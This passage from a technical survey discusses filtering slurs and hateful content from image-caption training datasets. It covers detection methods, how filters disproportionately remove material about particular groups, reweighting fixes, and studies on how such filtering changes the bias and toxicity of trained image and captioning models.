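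Mana and colleagues tested TIDIER only on prompts and generated images, so nobody knows how well it would work on training data. Its patterns may transfer fairly well to captions, because prompts and captions both tend to be short phrases without verbs, which TIDIER has a special method for splitting. But TIDIER altered 11% of the harmless prompts. At that rate, it would produce 22,000 false alarms in a dataset with 200,000 harmless captions that mention a group. The rate could be lower for captions, because the researchers chose harmless prompts that mention sensitive identities.

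The replacement step would not transfer to training data, because a caption has to describe an existing picture. The system can change a prompt to request a different scene, but if a photograph shows explosives, a caption about an airport is wrong. The original caption may also be accurate, for example in a news photograph of a Muslim engineer clearing mines. A pattern match should therefore only trigger a joint check of the caption and image.

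Patterns also catch only stereotypes that someone has recorded. When the researchers removed half of the terms and patterns from the graph, F1 fell only from 0.91 to 0.88 for explicit hate, but from 0.81 to 0.58 for implied hate. The graph is based mostly on English sources, and the researchers leave other languages to future work.

### Keeping the vocabulary current

New terms appear and old ones change their meaning, so a list becomes less useful unless someone maintains it. This matters more for newer datasets. LAION-5B came out in 2022, so its captions can't contain a code invented in 2024. A team filtering an old dataset mainly needs to add older terms that its list lacks, but with new web data it also has to keep up with new slang.

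Automatic methods for finding new coded terms are still unreliable. One approach is to look for words whose embeddings are close to those of known terms. When Firoozfar and colleagues tried this with an older type of word embedding, they classified 51.5% of posts correctly, fewer than the 55.2% they would have gotten by labeling every post harmless. *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024) found only two earlier studies on detecting English dog whistles, and both included only small tests on new dog whistles.

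*IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist slang, describes an earlier method that finds a community's special vocabulary from social patterns and changes over time in its conversations. A team can't apply this method directly to captions because they don't come with conversations. The team has to look for new terms on forums and social media, or get them from people who monitor those sites, and then search its captions for them.

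To propose new entries, TIDIER saves prompts and images that are unlike every known concept and that a separate classifier flags as harmful. It then groups similar items, turns stable groups into proposals and merges duplicates. A person has to approve each proposal before it enters the graph.

To test this, Mana and colleagues removed some concepts from the graph. The system flagged 79% of the prompts about the missing concepts and 3% of the harmless prompts. The flagged items led to 11 proposals, of which about nine were good (a precision of 0.82). After reviewers added the missing concepts, the system detected 87% of the prompts about them, up from 32% before the procedure.

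These results probably overstate how well the system would find new slang, because the concepts the researchers removed were already well known, and the separate classifier could recognize them as harmful. If a coded term is so new that the classifier labels it harmless, the system never saves it. New terms for groups already in the graph need a different search, which matches phrases from prompts to the existing concepts. CLIP failed at this because its scores for single terms were all too low to be useful, so the researchers used a small language model instead.

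People must therefore still do much of the work of updating a list. A team can collect candidates from community organizations, newer public lists, and captions that the list missed but semantic search or a classifier found. Someone who speaks the language should decide on each candidate and write the entry. The entry should give the term's language, sense and region, the period in which it is insulting, its word forms and common disguises, the group's neutral name, and a few example captions, including harmless ones.

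The team then searches the dataset for only the new entry, which takes little computing, and reviews a sample of the matches as it did for the original list. Reviewers should also recheck old entries, because a word may have become an insult or stopped being one since the team added it.

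## Who is removed along with the slurs

Slur filters produce more false alarms for some groups than for others. Harmless captions about a frequently insulted group often contain the same words as the insults, because members of the group reclaim slurs, historians quote them and campaigners object to them. A team that deletes every flagged image-text pair can therefore lose many ordinary pictures of the people it wanted to protect. Other filters, such as those for sexual images and irrelevant captions, can add to the loss.

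### Comparing removal rates

To check for this, a team counts the pairs about each group before and after filtering, and calculates

removal rate = pairs about the group that the filter removed / pairs about the group before filtering

In the invented dataset of 10 million captions, the word list flagged 20,000, or 0.2%. Suppose the team deletes them all. Group A appears in 200,000 pairs, 150 of them insulting, and Group B in 10,000 pairs, 400 of them insulting.

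| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs before filtering | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| Pairs removed | 400 | 600 |
| Removal rate | 0.2% | 6% |
| Insulting pairs removed | 100 | 300 |
| Harmless pairs removed | 300 | 300 |
| Share of all harmless pairs removed | 0.15% | 3.1% |

The filter removed image-text pairs about Group B at 30 times the rate for Group A. Part of the difference is justified, since people insult Group B more often. But the filter also removed harmless pairs about Group B at about 20 times the rate for Group A. A program can calculate the overall removal rate, but people have to read a sample to estimate the share of harmless pairs removed.

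Captions that mention a group by name are the easiest to count. OpenAI counted words such as "parent", "woman" and "kid" in hundreds of millions of captions in a few minutes. Before counting, someone should check what the words refer to. Hong and colleagues left "black" and "white" out of their analysis because captions with these words mostly described clothes.

Counting mentions of a group's ordinary name isn't enough to check a slur filter. The caption "[slur] asleep at a bus stop" doesn't contain that name, so deleting the pair removes a picture of someone from the group without changing the count. The team therefore also needs to count depictions, the pictures that show members of each group. Recaptioning can keep a picture but lose a mention, as when "lesbian wedding in Ohio" becomes "two women in white dresses".

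Depictions are harder to count. Software can guess gender and age from a face, though it makes more errors for some groups, but a face doesn't show someone's religion or sexual orientation. For most ethnic groups, it is better to have people label samples of removed and kept pairs, using the caption and source site as well as the picture. Small samples give only rough estimates. If the filter removed 5 of 100 sampled pairs about a group, the true removal rate could plausibly be between 2% and 11%.

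### What word lists remove

The best-known measurement of this kind covers only text. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues compared C4 with a version they built without Shutterstock's word list. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 7.6%. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% belonged to clusters of largely sexual content. Other clusters concerned medicine, religion, law and infant care.

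The researchers searched for 22 patterns of identity words for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. They compared the groups using pointwise mutual information (PMI), which here amounts to

PMI = log (removal rate of pages with the word / removal rate of all pages)

A PMI of 0 means that pages containing the word were removed at the average rate, and a positive value means they were removed more often. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the highest values, above those for racial and ethnic groups. The word lists used to filter COYO-700M, which included some of these words, probably had an even stronger effect on image captions.

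The researchers also wanted to know whose writing the list removed. They couldn't identify the writers, so they estimated each page's dialect with a model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data.

| Estimated dialect | Pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Pages in African American English were nearly seven times as likely to be removed as pages in White-aligned English. Informality may explain some of this gap, because casual pages contain more swearing and a model trained on tweets may be more likely to label them as African American English.

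However, the list isn't the main reason C4 has so little African American English. Only 0.07% of the finished dataset is in this dialect. Since the list removed 42% of pages in the dialect, they would have made up only about 0.11% without it.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared several filters on the same text. They first reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and training datasets, and found eight ways of dealing with harmful content, from word lists to human review. The reports for ten of the models they list, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, didn't mention any such method. Few developers had tried to limit the loss of text about vulnerable groups. One exception was the team behind the text dataset Dolma, which tested its toxicity classifier on different English dialects.

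The researchers then applied seven filters to five samples of about 103,000 English web pages each. Software found people's names and looked up their gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. An average sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people the software could identify. The researchers divided these people into Western and "post-colonial", a category that also includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

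| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Refined Hatebase list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Perspective API, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
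| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The Hatebase list is the closest to a slur filter. It removed mentions of post-colonial women at more than twice the rate of mentions of Western men, but this was only about 48 mentions per sample. Shutterstock's list removed many more mentions of people, and removed women more often than men. Women's share of all mentions still fell only from 21.5% to 21.2%, so nearly all of the imbalance comes from the web pages. The two similarity filters, which select for quality rather than safety, removed men more often than women and kept most of the sentences that the other filters flagged as toxic.

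The matched words explain some of these results. The five most common matches for Shutterstock's list were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Since the study covered only text that named people, many of the matches for "dick" probably referred to men named Dick. The most common matches for the Hatebase list included "slave", "blacks" and "married to", a phrase that appears in many harmless biographies.

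Not all of the removals were mistakes. Among Western women, the filters removed pornographic actors most often, although that occupation wasn't one of the five most common in the full samples. A team may want to exclude pornography, but the same step also removes sentences about the women who work in it.

In a follow-up by Stranisci and colleagues, Shutterstock's list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The Hatebase list flagged 3.5% and 5.7% respectively, because it has no terms for transgender people. It therefore keeps harmless text about them but also misses slurs against them, so a low removal rate isn't always a good sign.

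These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of four filters had already flagged, so they show which filter was responsible rather than how often text about a group is removed. The highest figure, 99.3% for Shutterstock's list and mentions of Central Americans, doesn't mean that the list would remove nearly all text about Central America.

### What image filters remove

Teams usually filter out sexual images as well as slurs, and the image filtering can remove many more people. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three widely used classifiers and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities. The classifiers also made more errors on pictures of younger and lighter-skinned people.

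Newer models don't all have the same bias. In *Architecture Matters*, Zawadzka and Głomb tested models that take an image and explain their moderation decisions in words. Some were stricter with pictures of men and others with pictures of women. A team can't assume it knows which group its filter will disadvantage, so it has to test the model it plans to use.

Combining several classifiers can widen the gap between groups in how often harmless images are removed. For MONET, Aubin and colleagues removed an image if any of three detectors flagged it, accepting some false positives to miss fewer sexual images. Suppose each detector wrongly flags 3% of harmless pictures of women and 1% of harmless pictures of men, and no picture is wrongly flagged by more than one detector. Together they remove 9% of the harmless pictures of women and 3% of those of men. The ratio is still three to one, but the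 gap has grown from 2 percentage points to 6.

When OpenAI filtered violent and sexual images out of DALL·E 2's training data, the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions fell by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would now account for 47.8% of their combined uses. OpenAI suggests that the original data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, and that the classifiers may also have been biased. Labeling a sample of the removed images could separate these explanations, which word counts can't do.

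### The CLIP filter's effect on groups

The CLIP filter removes pairs because the text and image don't match well, not because they are offensive. But it removes far more pairs than any slur filter would, so its effect on groups can be much larger.

Hong and colleagues applied CLIP filtering to the small version of CommonPool, which has 12.8 million pairs. They kept the 30% with the highest scores, as DataComp does. They then searched the captions for the identity words that Dodge, Sap and colleagues had used for C4, and calculated the share of each group's pairs that the filter kept. This share was much lower for captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "transgender" than for those with other identity words. The result resembles the one for C4, although CLIP has no list of forbidden words.

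They also ran 100,000 images through Amazon's face-analysis software and compared about 11,000 that showed exactly one face. Before filtering, there were 42.1% more images of men than of women. Afterward, there were 63.9% more. The pass rate for men was 3.8 percentage points higher, which implies rates of about 28.6% and 24.8%:

1.421 × 28.6 / 24.8 = 1.639

The filter removes a larger share of a group that was already underrepresented, which Hong and colleagues call "exclusion amplification". A second method, which compared each face with photographs of people who had stated their own gender and race, also gave a lower pass rate for women (24.9%) than for men (27.6%).

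White people made up most of the faces both before and after filtering, but the filter didn't consistently favor them. By the second method, images of Black people had the highest pass rate, followed by images of Latino, white and Asian people.

The caption and face counts also differed on how the filter affects women. Captions with "woman" or "women" had a pass rate of 61%, compared with 48% for all English captions and 30% for captions overall. The English rate is the fairer comparison because "woman" and "women" are English words. The face count, which includes captions in every language and captions that don't mention gender, showed a loss of women's pictures that a count of English mentions alone would have missed.

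Language probably explains much of the filter's Western bias too, since OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions. After English, Western languages such as Spanish, Dutch and French had the highest pass rates. Pairs from non-Western sites and countries passed less often, but the gap was smaller when the researchers looked only at English captions. They caution that their results don't prove that a person's identity caused the removal. Some groups may appear more often on sites with poor alt-text, for example.

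CommonPool had already gone through DataComp's safety filters, so the study can't show whom those filters removed. Teams should count after every step, because the effects multiply. If a dataset went through filters like OpenAI's and then the CLIP filter, with the rates above, it would keep pictures of men at about

(0.94 × 28.6) / (0.86 × 24.8) = 1.26

times the rate for women, even though neither step alone has a ratio above 1.16.

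### Reweighting the remaining pairs

One fix keeps the filter unchanged but adjusts how much each remaining pair counts in training. OpenAI gives the example of a dataset that is half cat pictures and half dog pictures. If a filter removes 50% of the cat pictures and 75% of the dog pictures, two-thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Counting every remaining dog picture twice restores the balance.

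OpenAI automated this so that nobody had to choose which groups to correct. It trained a classifier on equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets to estimate which dataset an image came from. Each remaining image then got the weight

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

where P(unfiltered | image) is the estimated probability that the image came from the unfiltered dataset. If this is 0.8, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The training software multiplies the image's penalty by this number, which has roughly the same effect as including the image four times.

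In the example, dogs make up half of the unfiltered pictures and a third of the filtered ones. The probability for a dog picture is therefore (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6, and its weight is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The same calculation gives a cat picture a weight of 0.75, so each dog picture counts twice as much as each cat picture, as intended.

OpenAI used a simple classifier, built on a small CLIP model, because a more powerful one might have learned exactly what the filter removes instead of picking up broader changes, such as pictures of women becoming rarer. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" differed from those in the unfiltered data by only about 1%, one higher and one lower. Most of the other words OpenAI checked also moved closer to their original frequencies.

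A team could use the same reweighting method to make up for pictures of an ethnic group lost to a slur filter, provided the classifier can recognize the difference. But reweighting can't restore variety. If a filter has removed every picture of a Pride parade, giving more weight to portraits of gay couples won't teach a model what a parade looks like. Reweighting also gives more weight to any insults the filter missed. The team should first fix the filter as far as possible, then read some of the pairs with the highest weights before training on them.

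### Narrower filters, exceptions and outside review

A narrower filter avoids some of the loss. OpenAI reports in its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) that it loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added specific ones for subcategories such as graphic sexual content and hateful imagery. The company says this gave it more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women, but it gives no figures for either effect.

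Stability AI made a similar change to Stable Diffusion for version 2, removing adult content with LAION's safety filter. The filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", according to the company's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). Users had trouble generating people, so Stability AI loosened the filter and trained the model further for version 2.1. Counting faces before and after filtering could have revealed the problem before the company trained and released version 2.

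A narrower caption filter targets slurs instead of anything toxic. For example, a team concerned with ethnic slurs could use only Detoxify's identity-attack score and a word list, and remove far fewer pairs than DataComp did. The team would then need other filters for other harmful content, each with its own definition, examples and tests.

Exceptions take less work when a few words cause most of the harm. If a list includes "slave", as the Hatebase list does, it flags the caption "Frederick Douglass, who was born a slave in Maryland". Deleting such pairs would remove many historical portraits of Black people. The team could take the word off the list, but that would also let through pornographic captions that use it. Sending the matches to a model that checks the caption and image together takes more computation but can separate the portraits from the pornography. To find such words, the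 team should sort the removed pairs by group and by matched term, since a term that causes few losses overall may cause most of one group's losses.

People from the affected groups can often recognize these terms and suggest exceptions. Stranisci and colleagues recommend asking them how training data should represent their identity. The study's annotators were two linguistics students, so their judgments don't show what the affected groups would want. Consulting people from those groups takes time and money and exposes them to insults, and they won't always agree, as the annotators of reclaimed slurs showed. It makes sense to ask them to review the word list, the exceptions and a sample of removed pairs rather than every match.

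Developers can also help outside reviewers by publishing removal rates by group along with each filter. This takes little work once the team has done the counts, and it would let others find a problem without repeating the whole procedure.

### The risk of keeping more abuse

These repairs keep more material about a group, which can also mean keeping more abuse of it. The 2021 audit of LAION-400M found that searches for "Latina" and "Desi" returned pornography, so keeping more of these pairs would hardly have been an improvement. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) retrieved the 100 images in LAION-2B-en closest to each country's name followed by "body". Over 90% of the images for Japan were explicit, compared with an average of 22% for all countries. The word "body" makes nude pictures more likely, and CLIP's own associations affect the ranking, but these don't easily explain why Japan's share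 was four times the average.

The C4 study also supports the objection. The researchers read samples of 50 removed pages for "lesbian" and "gay" and found that only 22% and 36%, respectively, were inoffensive. Restoring all the removed pages would therefore have brought back more offensive or sexual pages than harmless ones. High pass rates can also be a bad sign. Hong and colleagues found that captions with Asian or Latino identity words were more likely to pass the CLIP filter if they also mentioned women rather than men, which the researchers suggest may reflect sexual stereotypes.

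People who read similar material can disagree about which harm is worse. When Stranisci and colleagues asked their two annotators to explain their decisions, 37 explanations for keeping a sentence concerned the representation of a racial group, while 32 for removing one concerned racial objectification. The annotators wanted to remove some advertisements for sex work because the ads treated women as commodities, and to keep others because removing them would make sex workers less visible.

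If people insult one group more often, even a perfect filter will remove more image-text pairs about that group. This is a good reason not to restore every removed pair or aim for equal removal rates. It is a much weaker objection to repairs that restore mainly harmless pairs, and a team can measure whether a repair does this.

In the invented example, insults made up 4% of the pairs about Group B before filtering and 1.1% afterward (100 of 9,400). Suppose exceptions and review restore 250 of the 300 harmless pairs the filter removed, but also let 20 insults back in. The share of insults would rise only to 1.2% (120 of 9,670). If a sample of the restored pairs turned out to be mostly insults, the team should withdraw the exceptions responsible and look for narrower ones.

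## What filtering does to the bias of trained models

No published experiment appears to have removed only the slurs from a set of captions, trained a model on the rest, and measured whether it became less biased. Existing studies changed something else, such as the share of unsafe images, or compared models whose training data differ in many ways, so they give only a rough idea of what a slur filter would do to a model.

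"Bias" can refer to three different outcomes, and a filter could improve one without affecting the others:

- The model produces slurs. A captioning model may write one, an image generator may draw one on a sign, and CLIP may rank one as the best description of a person.
- The model produces hateful images, such as racist caricatures.
- The model treats groups differently in ordinary use. For example, a generator may draw only men when a user asks for doctors, or CLIP may match photographs of Black men with the word "criminal".

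| Outcome | Best available evidence | Strength as evidence about removing slurs |
|---|---|---|
| Slurs in the output | An experiment that added toxic captions to training data | Moderate |
| Hateful images | An experiment that varied the share of unsafe images | Weak, though strong for unsafe images in general |
| Unequal treatment | Comparisons of datasets with finished models, and a retraining experiment on text | Weak |

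The missing experiment would need at least three training runs: one on the original dataset, one with the pairs that contain slurs removed, and one with an equal number of harmless pairs about the same groups removed instead. The last run is needed because removing pairs with slurs also removes pictures of the targeted groups, which could on its own change how the model treats them.

Slurs are also so rare that their effect could be hard to detect. If one caption in 10,000 contains a slur, the small version of CommonPool, with 12.8 million pairs, has only 1,280 such captions, targeting many different groups. Researchers could make the effect easier to detect by adding slurs to the training data in known amounts, as they have done with other harmful content.

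### Slurs in captions

Slurs turn up even in captions written for a research dataset. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) searched for a list of profane words in the training captions of COCO, a collection of photographs with five human-written captions each. They found 1,691 matches, in 0.40% of the sentences. The matches included racial slurs as well as homophobic and sexist language, but the researchers didn't count the slurs separately.

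They then trained six captioning models on COCO and examined the models' captions for 10,969 other photographs. The three newer models sometimes used offensive words, but none of the six appeared to have learned the slurs.

Rarity only partly explains why a model leaves some words out of its captions. Zhao and colleagues point out that "Japanese" occurs 69 times in the training captions, but one of the newer models never used it in its own captions. The same model used "soaked" six times, although that word occurs only 61 times in the training data.

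A captioning model favors likely words, so it may have learned a slur without ever writing it. A learned slur is more likely to affect CLIP's output because CLIP doesn't have to generate the word. If a user types a slur into a CLIP-based search engine, even a weak association between the slur and certain pictures can determine which ones appear first.

Wang, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *ToViLaG*, came closest to testing the effect of offensive captions. They further trained finished models on 100,000 image-text pairs, of which 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% or 10% were toxic. For captioning models, each toxic pair combined a harmless image with a toxic caption, and so resembled an ordinary photograph with a slur in its caption. The researchers found some of these captions in existing datasets and made others by replacing a few words in harmless captions.

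Two of the three captioning models tested became clearly more toxic as the share of toxic pairs rose. The third, GIT, was more toxic to begin with and changed less. This is good evidence that training on offensive captions can make a model's own captions more offensive, and it suggests that removing them from the training data would help.

The experiment doesn't show how much removing slurs would help. Its definition of toxicity also includes threats and sexual language, and even the lowest share of toxic captions, 1%, is about three times the Hate Content Rate of LAION-2B-en. A model may also learn more from toxic captions at the end of its training than from the same captions mixed in from the start.

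Blocking offensive words in the output is only a partial substitute for cleaning the data. When Wang and colleagues prevented BLIP, another captioning model, from using words on Shutterstock's list, the share of pornographic, violent and bloody images that led to at least one toxic caption fell only from 34.6% to 26.7%.

### Slurs drawn inside pictures

Many image generators can now write legible text, and they will write a slur if prompted to. Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues inserted 437 offensive English words, including racial slurs, into 218 prompt templates for *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025). A typical template describes a little panda holding a sign with the word on it.

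Text recognition software extracted the text from the resulting pictures, and Detoxify scored it. Detoxify flagged the text in 91% of the pictures from FLUX, 76% from Stable Diffusion 3, 65% from Infinity, 61% from DeepFloyd IF and 50% from Stable Diffusion XL. The true rates are probably higher, because the software misses some misspelled slurs that a person would recognize. The differences between models may therefore reflect how well they spell more than how safe they are.

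Every prompt contained the offensive word, so the test shows that the models can copy slurs from a prompt but doesn't show that they learned them from captions. A generator that can put any shop's name on a sign can probably also spell a slur that none of its training captions contained. Removing slurs from the training data would then do little to stop the model from fulfilling such requests. To find out what the data contributed, researchers could use prompts that don't mention a slur, such as "a wall covered in graffiti", and count how often slurs appear in the images.

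The three existing safety methods that Kumar and colleagues tested didn't solve the problem either, because they generally damaged harmless text about as much as offensive text. One of them, AURA, weakens the parts of a model that are active when it produces toxic text. It lowered the match between requested and drawn letters from 90 to 58 out of 100 for harmless words and from 93 to 56 for offensive ones.

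The researchers' own method retrains the text encoder, the part of the generator that turns a prompt into numbers. Whether it is better depends on the measure. The letter-matching score fell more for harmless words (from 90 to 60) than for offensive ones (from 93 to 69). But when measured by how many letters someone would have to change to get the requested word, the method damaged offensive words almost three times as much as harmless ones.

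In the conference version of the paper, Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) instead retrain only the layers that draw text. They use pairs of pictures that differ only in one word of their text, which is offensive in one picture and replaced with a harmless word in the other. They report that the model learns to avoid harmful text while preserving harmless text and image quality.

The text encoder could also limit what a caption filter achieves. Developers often use a pretrained language model as the encoder and leave it unchanged while they train the image generator. If the language model's training text contained slurs, the model probably gives similar embeddings to a slur and to the ordinary name of the group it targets. A prompt with the slur could then produce pictures of the group even if no caption contained the slur. Nobody seems to have tested this with slurs. CLIP learns its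 text embeddings from image-text pairs, so removing slurs from those pairs should affect it more directly.

### Retraining a generator on different shares of unsafe images

In the best-controlled experiment on filtering, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026, *No Safe Dose*) trained the same image generator on seven datasets that differed in size and in their share of unsafe images. They started with 7.94 million computer-generated images and used LlavaGuard to check each one against its nine-category safety policy. It labeled 96,000 images, or 1.2%, as unsafe.

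The researchers made one dataset by removing these images and others by adding copies of them. Each trained model then generated 10,000 images, 1,000 from safe prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts, which are designed to elicit unsafe content. The researchers used LlavaGuard to evaluate the generated images.

| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images, with copies | Unsafe output, all prompts | Unsafe output, adversarial prompts | Unsafe output, safe prompts |
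|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 8 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 8 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,000 | 21.5% | 23.8% | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% | 26.0% | 1.4% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% | 29.0% | 1.5% |

Unsafe output rose with the share of unsafe training images, but most of the increase came at low shares. Raising the share from 0% to 1.2% added 4 percentage points to the rate of unsafe output, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% added less than 1. The model trained without unsafe images also had the lowest rate when measured with three other safety classifiers. Filtering didn't measurably reduce image quality.

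The effect appeared only with adversarial prompts. With safe prompts, about 1% of the output was unsafe regardless of the training data, a rate the researchers consider within the classifier's margin of error. Adversarial prompts made up 90% of the total, so the overall rates are high and don't describe ordinary use.

The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output when mixed into 8 million images and 26.2% when mixed into 1 million. Each model trained on 25.6 million examples in total, including repeats, so each image appeared about three times in training with the larger dataset and about 26 times with the smaller one. Unsafe images therefore made up a much larger share of the training examples with the smaller dataset.

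Friedrich and colleagues trained another model for twice as long on data with 0.6% unsafe images, to separate the effect of the proportion of unsafe images from the effect of repetition. The model saw twice as many unsafe examples, but its unsafe output rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. Dataset size made little difference between 1 million and 8 million images, though the model trained on only 100,000 did worse, perhaps because its data were less varied.

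If captions work the same way, a team should judge a slur filter by the share of remaining captions that contain slurs rather than the number it removed. Adding millions of clean pairs would also help by lowering that share.

### The unsafe output that remains after filtering

Even the model trained without any images labeled unsafe produced 16.6% unsafe output. Friedrich and colleagues tried to find out where this came from.

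LlavaGuard might have missed some unsafe images, so the researchers removed every image that any of four safety models flagged. This discarded another 14.7% of the dataset, but unsafe output fell only to 13.6%. They also suspected that the computer-generated training images were responsible for the unsafe output, so they trained on about 1.5 million real images from MONET instead, again without those that LlavaGuard flagged. Unsafe output rose to 23.1%.

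Changing the text encoder helped more. The rate was 9.6% with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP designed to avoid unsafe content. The researchers attribute what remains mainly to the generator's ability to combine harmless elements into an unsafe picture. For example, a model that has learned to draw a man, a knife and blood separately can combine them into a picture of a stabbing.

The same probably applies to racist images. A generator trained without racist cartoons could still combine exaggerated features, a style of dress and a degrading activity if a prompt describes them.

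Later training can also undo some of the benefit. The researchers trained each model further on about 3,000 attractive pictures that all four safety models had judged safe. Unsafe output from the model with the cleanest data rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. This was still lower than the other models' rates after the same training, but the gap had narrowed. The researchers suggest that the extra training made the models better at producing realistic images in general, including unsafe ones. A developer who filters slurs should therefore test the finished product as well as the model from the first stage of training.

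### What happened to hateful images

The results for hate are much less clear. Only 3.2% of the unsafe training images, or about 3,000, fell into LlavaGuard's category for hate, humiliation and harassment. Across all seven datasets, Friedrich and colleagues found no significant correlation between the share of unsafe training images and the amount of hateful output.

The table shows the results for the four largest datasets. The middle column is an estimate that accounts for the researchers adding equal numbers of copies from all nine categories, which made hateful images a larger share of the unsafe ones.

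| Unsafe share of training images | Estimated hateful share of training images | Hateful images among 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 57 |
| 1.2% | 0.04% | 45 |
| 5% | 0.5% | 99 |
| 9.6% | 1.0% | 121 |

Removing the 3,000 or so hateful images from the original data didn't reduce hateful output. The model trained without them produced slightly more, though a difference of 12 images could easily be chance. Models trained on the two datasets with many added copies produced about twice as much hateful output.

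The researchers suggest that hate depends on context, so the text encoder may matter more than the training images. A simpler explanation, also consistent with the estimates, is that hateful images were too rare in the original data to have a measurable effect. Rarity would also make the effect of slurs hard to measure.

Checking with other classifiers helps less for hate than for nudity, because one of the other three, ShieldGemma 2, doesn't check for hate. The adversarial prompts may also determine most of the hateful content, since they already describe it.

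The researchers labeled images, not captions, so the experiment doesn't test a slur filter. Models had also written or expanded many of the captions, so those captions probably contained few slurs.

Friedrich and colleagues also tested 17 openly available generators released between October 2022 and early 2026. On their prompts, the share of unsafe output rose by about 6 percentage points a year. Hate was one of the two categories that rose most steeply, while nudity stayed flat. This is consistent with developers filtering sexual content but paying less attention to hate, though newer models may also follow hateful prompts more accurately.

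### "Criminal" labels and the size of the dataset

Most evidence on how models treat groups in ordinary use comes from models that were already trained. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, tested 14 CLIP models trained on LAION-400M or LAION-2B-en. They used 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, in which everyone wears the same gray T-shirt and has a neutral expression. The people pictured stated their own race and gender.

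For each portrait, a model had to choose among eight descriptions: "a photo of a human being" and similar phrases with "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The researchers converted the cosine similarities into probabilities:

P(j) = exp(100 × s_j) / Σ_k exp(100 × s_k)

Here s_j is the similarity between the portrait and description *j*. Because of the factor of 100, small differences in similarity strongly affect the probabilities. If "criminal" scores 0.23 and "human being" 0.22, "criminal" gets e¹, or about 2.7, times the probability of "human being".

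Only three of the model designs had a version trained on each dataset, LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en. The table shows how often each version chose "criminal" for men.

| Model | Parameters | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | 151 million | 99% → 80% | 98% → 51% | 89% → 33% | 89% → 10% |
| ViT-B-16 | 150 million | 89% → 49% | 84% → 38% | 63% → 27% | 42% → 10% |
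| ViT-L-14 | 428 million | 12% → 77% | 2% → 71% | 8% → 61% | 0% → 29% |

With the larger dataset, the two smaller models chose "criminal" less often, but the large model chose it much more often. The paper's summary gives the large model's increases for Black and Latino men as 65% and 69%, but these are percentage points. For Latino men, the rate rose from about one in 50 to more than two in three.

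The increase is smaller if the other insulting labels are included. The large model's use of "suspicious person" fell by 65 points for Black men and 75 points for Latino men, so one insulting label mostly replaced another. Its use of "human being" rose by only 1 point for Black men and 6 for Latino men, but it rose by 50 for Asian men and fell by 56 for white women.

These results are good evidence that models trained on LAION data can treat groups very differently. They can't show how much slurs contributed, because the researchers didn't remove any captions and "criminal" isn't a slur. LAION-2B-en has a higher Hate Content Rate than LAION-400M, but if that had been the main cause, the two smaller models should have gotten worse too. The datasets also differ in size and in the threshold of LAION's CLIP filter, and the training runs differed in other ways, such as batch size.

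Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that using other labels, or a synonym for "human being", could reverse the results. They still attribute the harm they measured to the larger dataset. That conclusion is too strong, because two of the three designs improved on the "criminal" labels.

### How closely gender bias follows the captions

Counting which people appear with which words is a more direct way to connect data and bias. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) did this for the whole dataset, using software to find people in the images and a classifier to label the apparent gender and ethnicity of almost 200 million of them.

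The researchers then took more than 2,000 words for occupations and social roles, such as "sailor". For each word, they selected the images that had the word in their captions and showed only women or only men. They used the share of these images that showed women as their measure of bias in the dataset.

For CLIP, they measured how much closer a word was to pictures of women than to pictures of men:

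d = (average similarity to women − average similarity to men) / standard deviation of all similarities

A positive value means the model associates the word more with women. For Stable Diffusion, the researchers generated 100 pictures per word with prompts such as "A picture of a sailor" and counted how many showed women.

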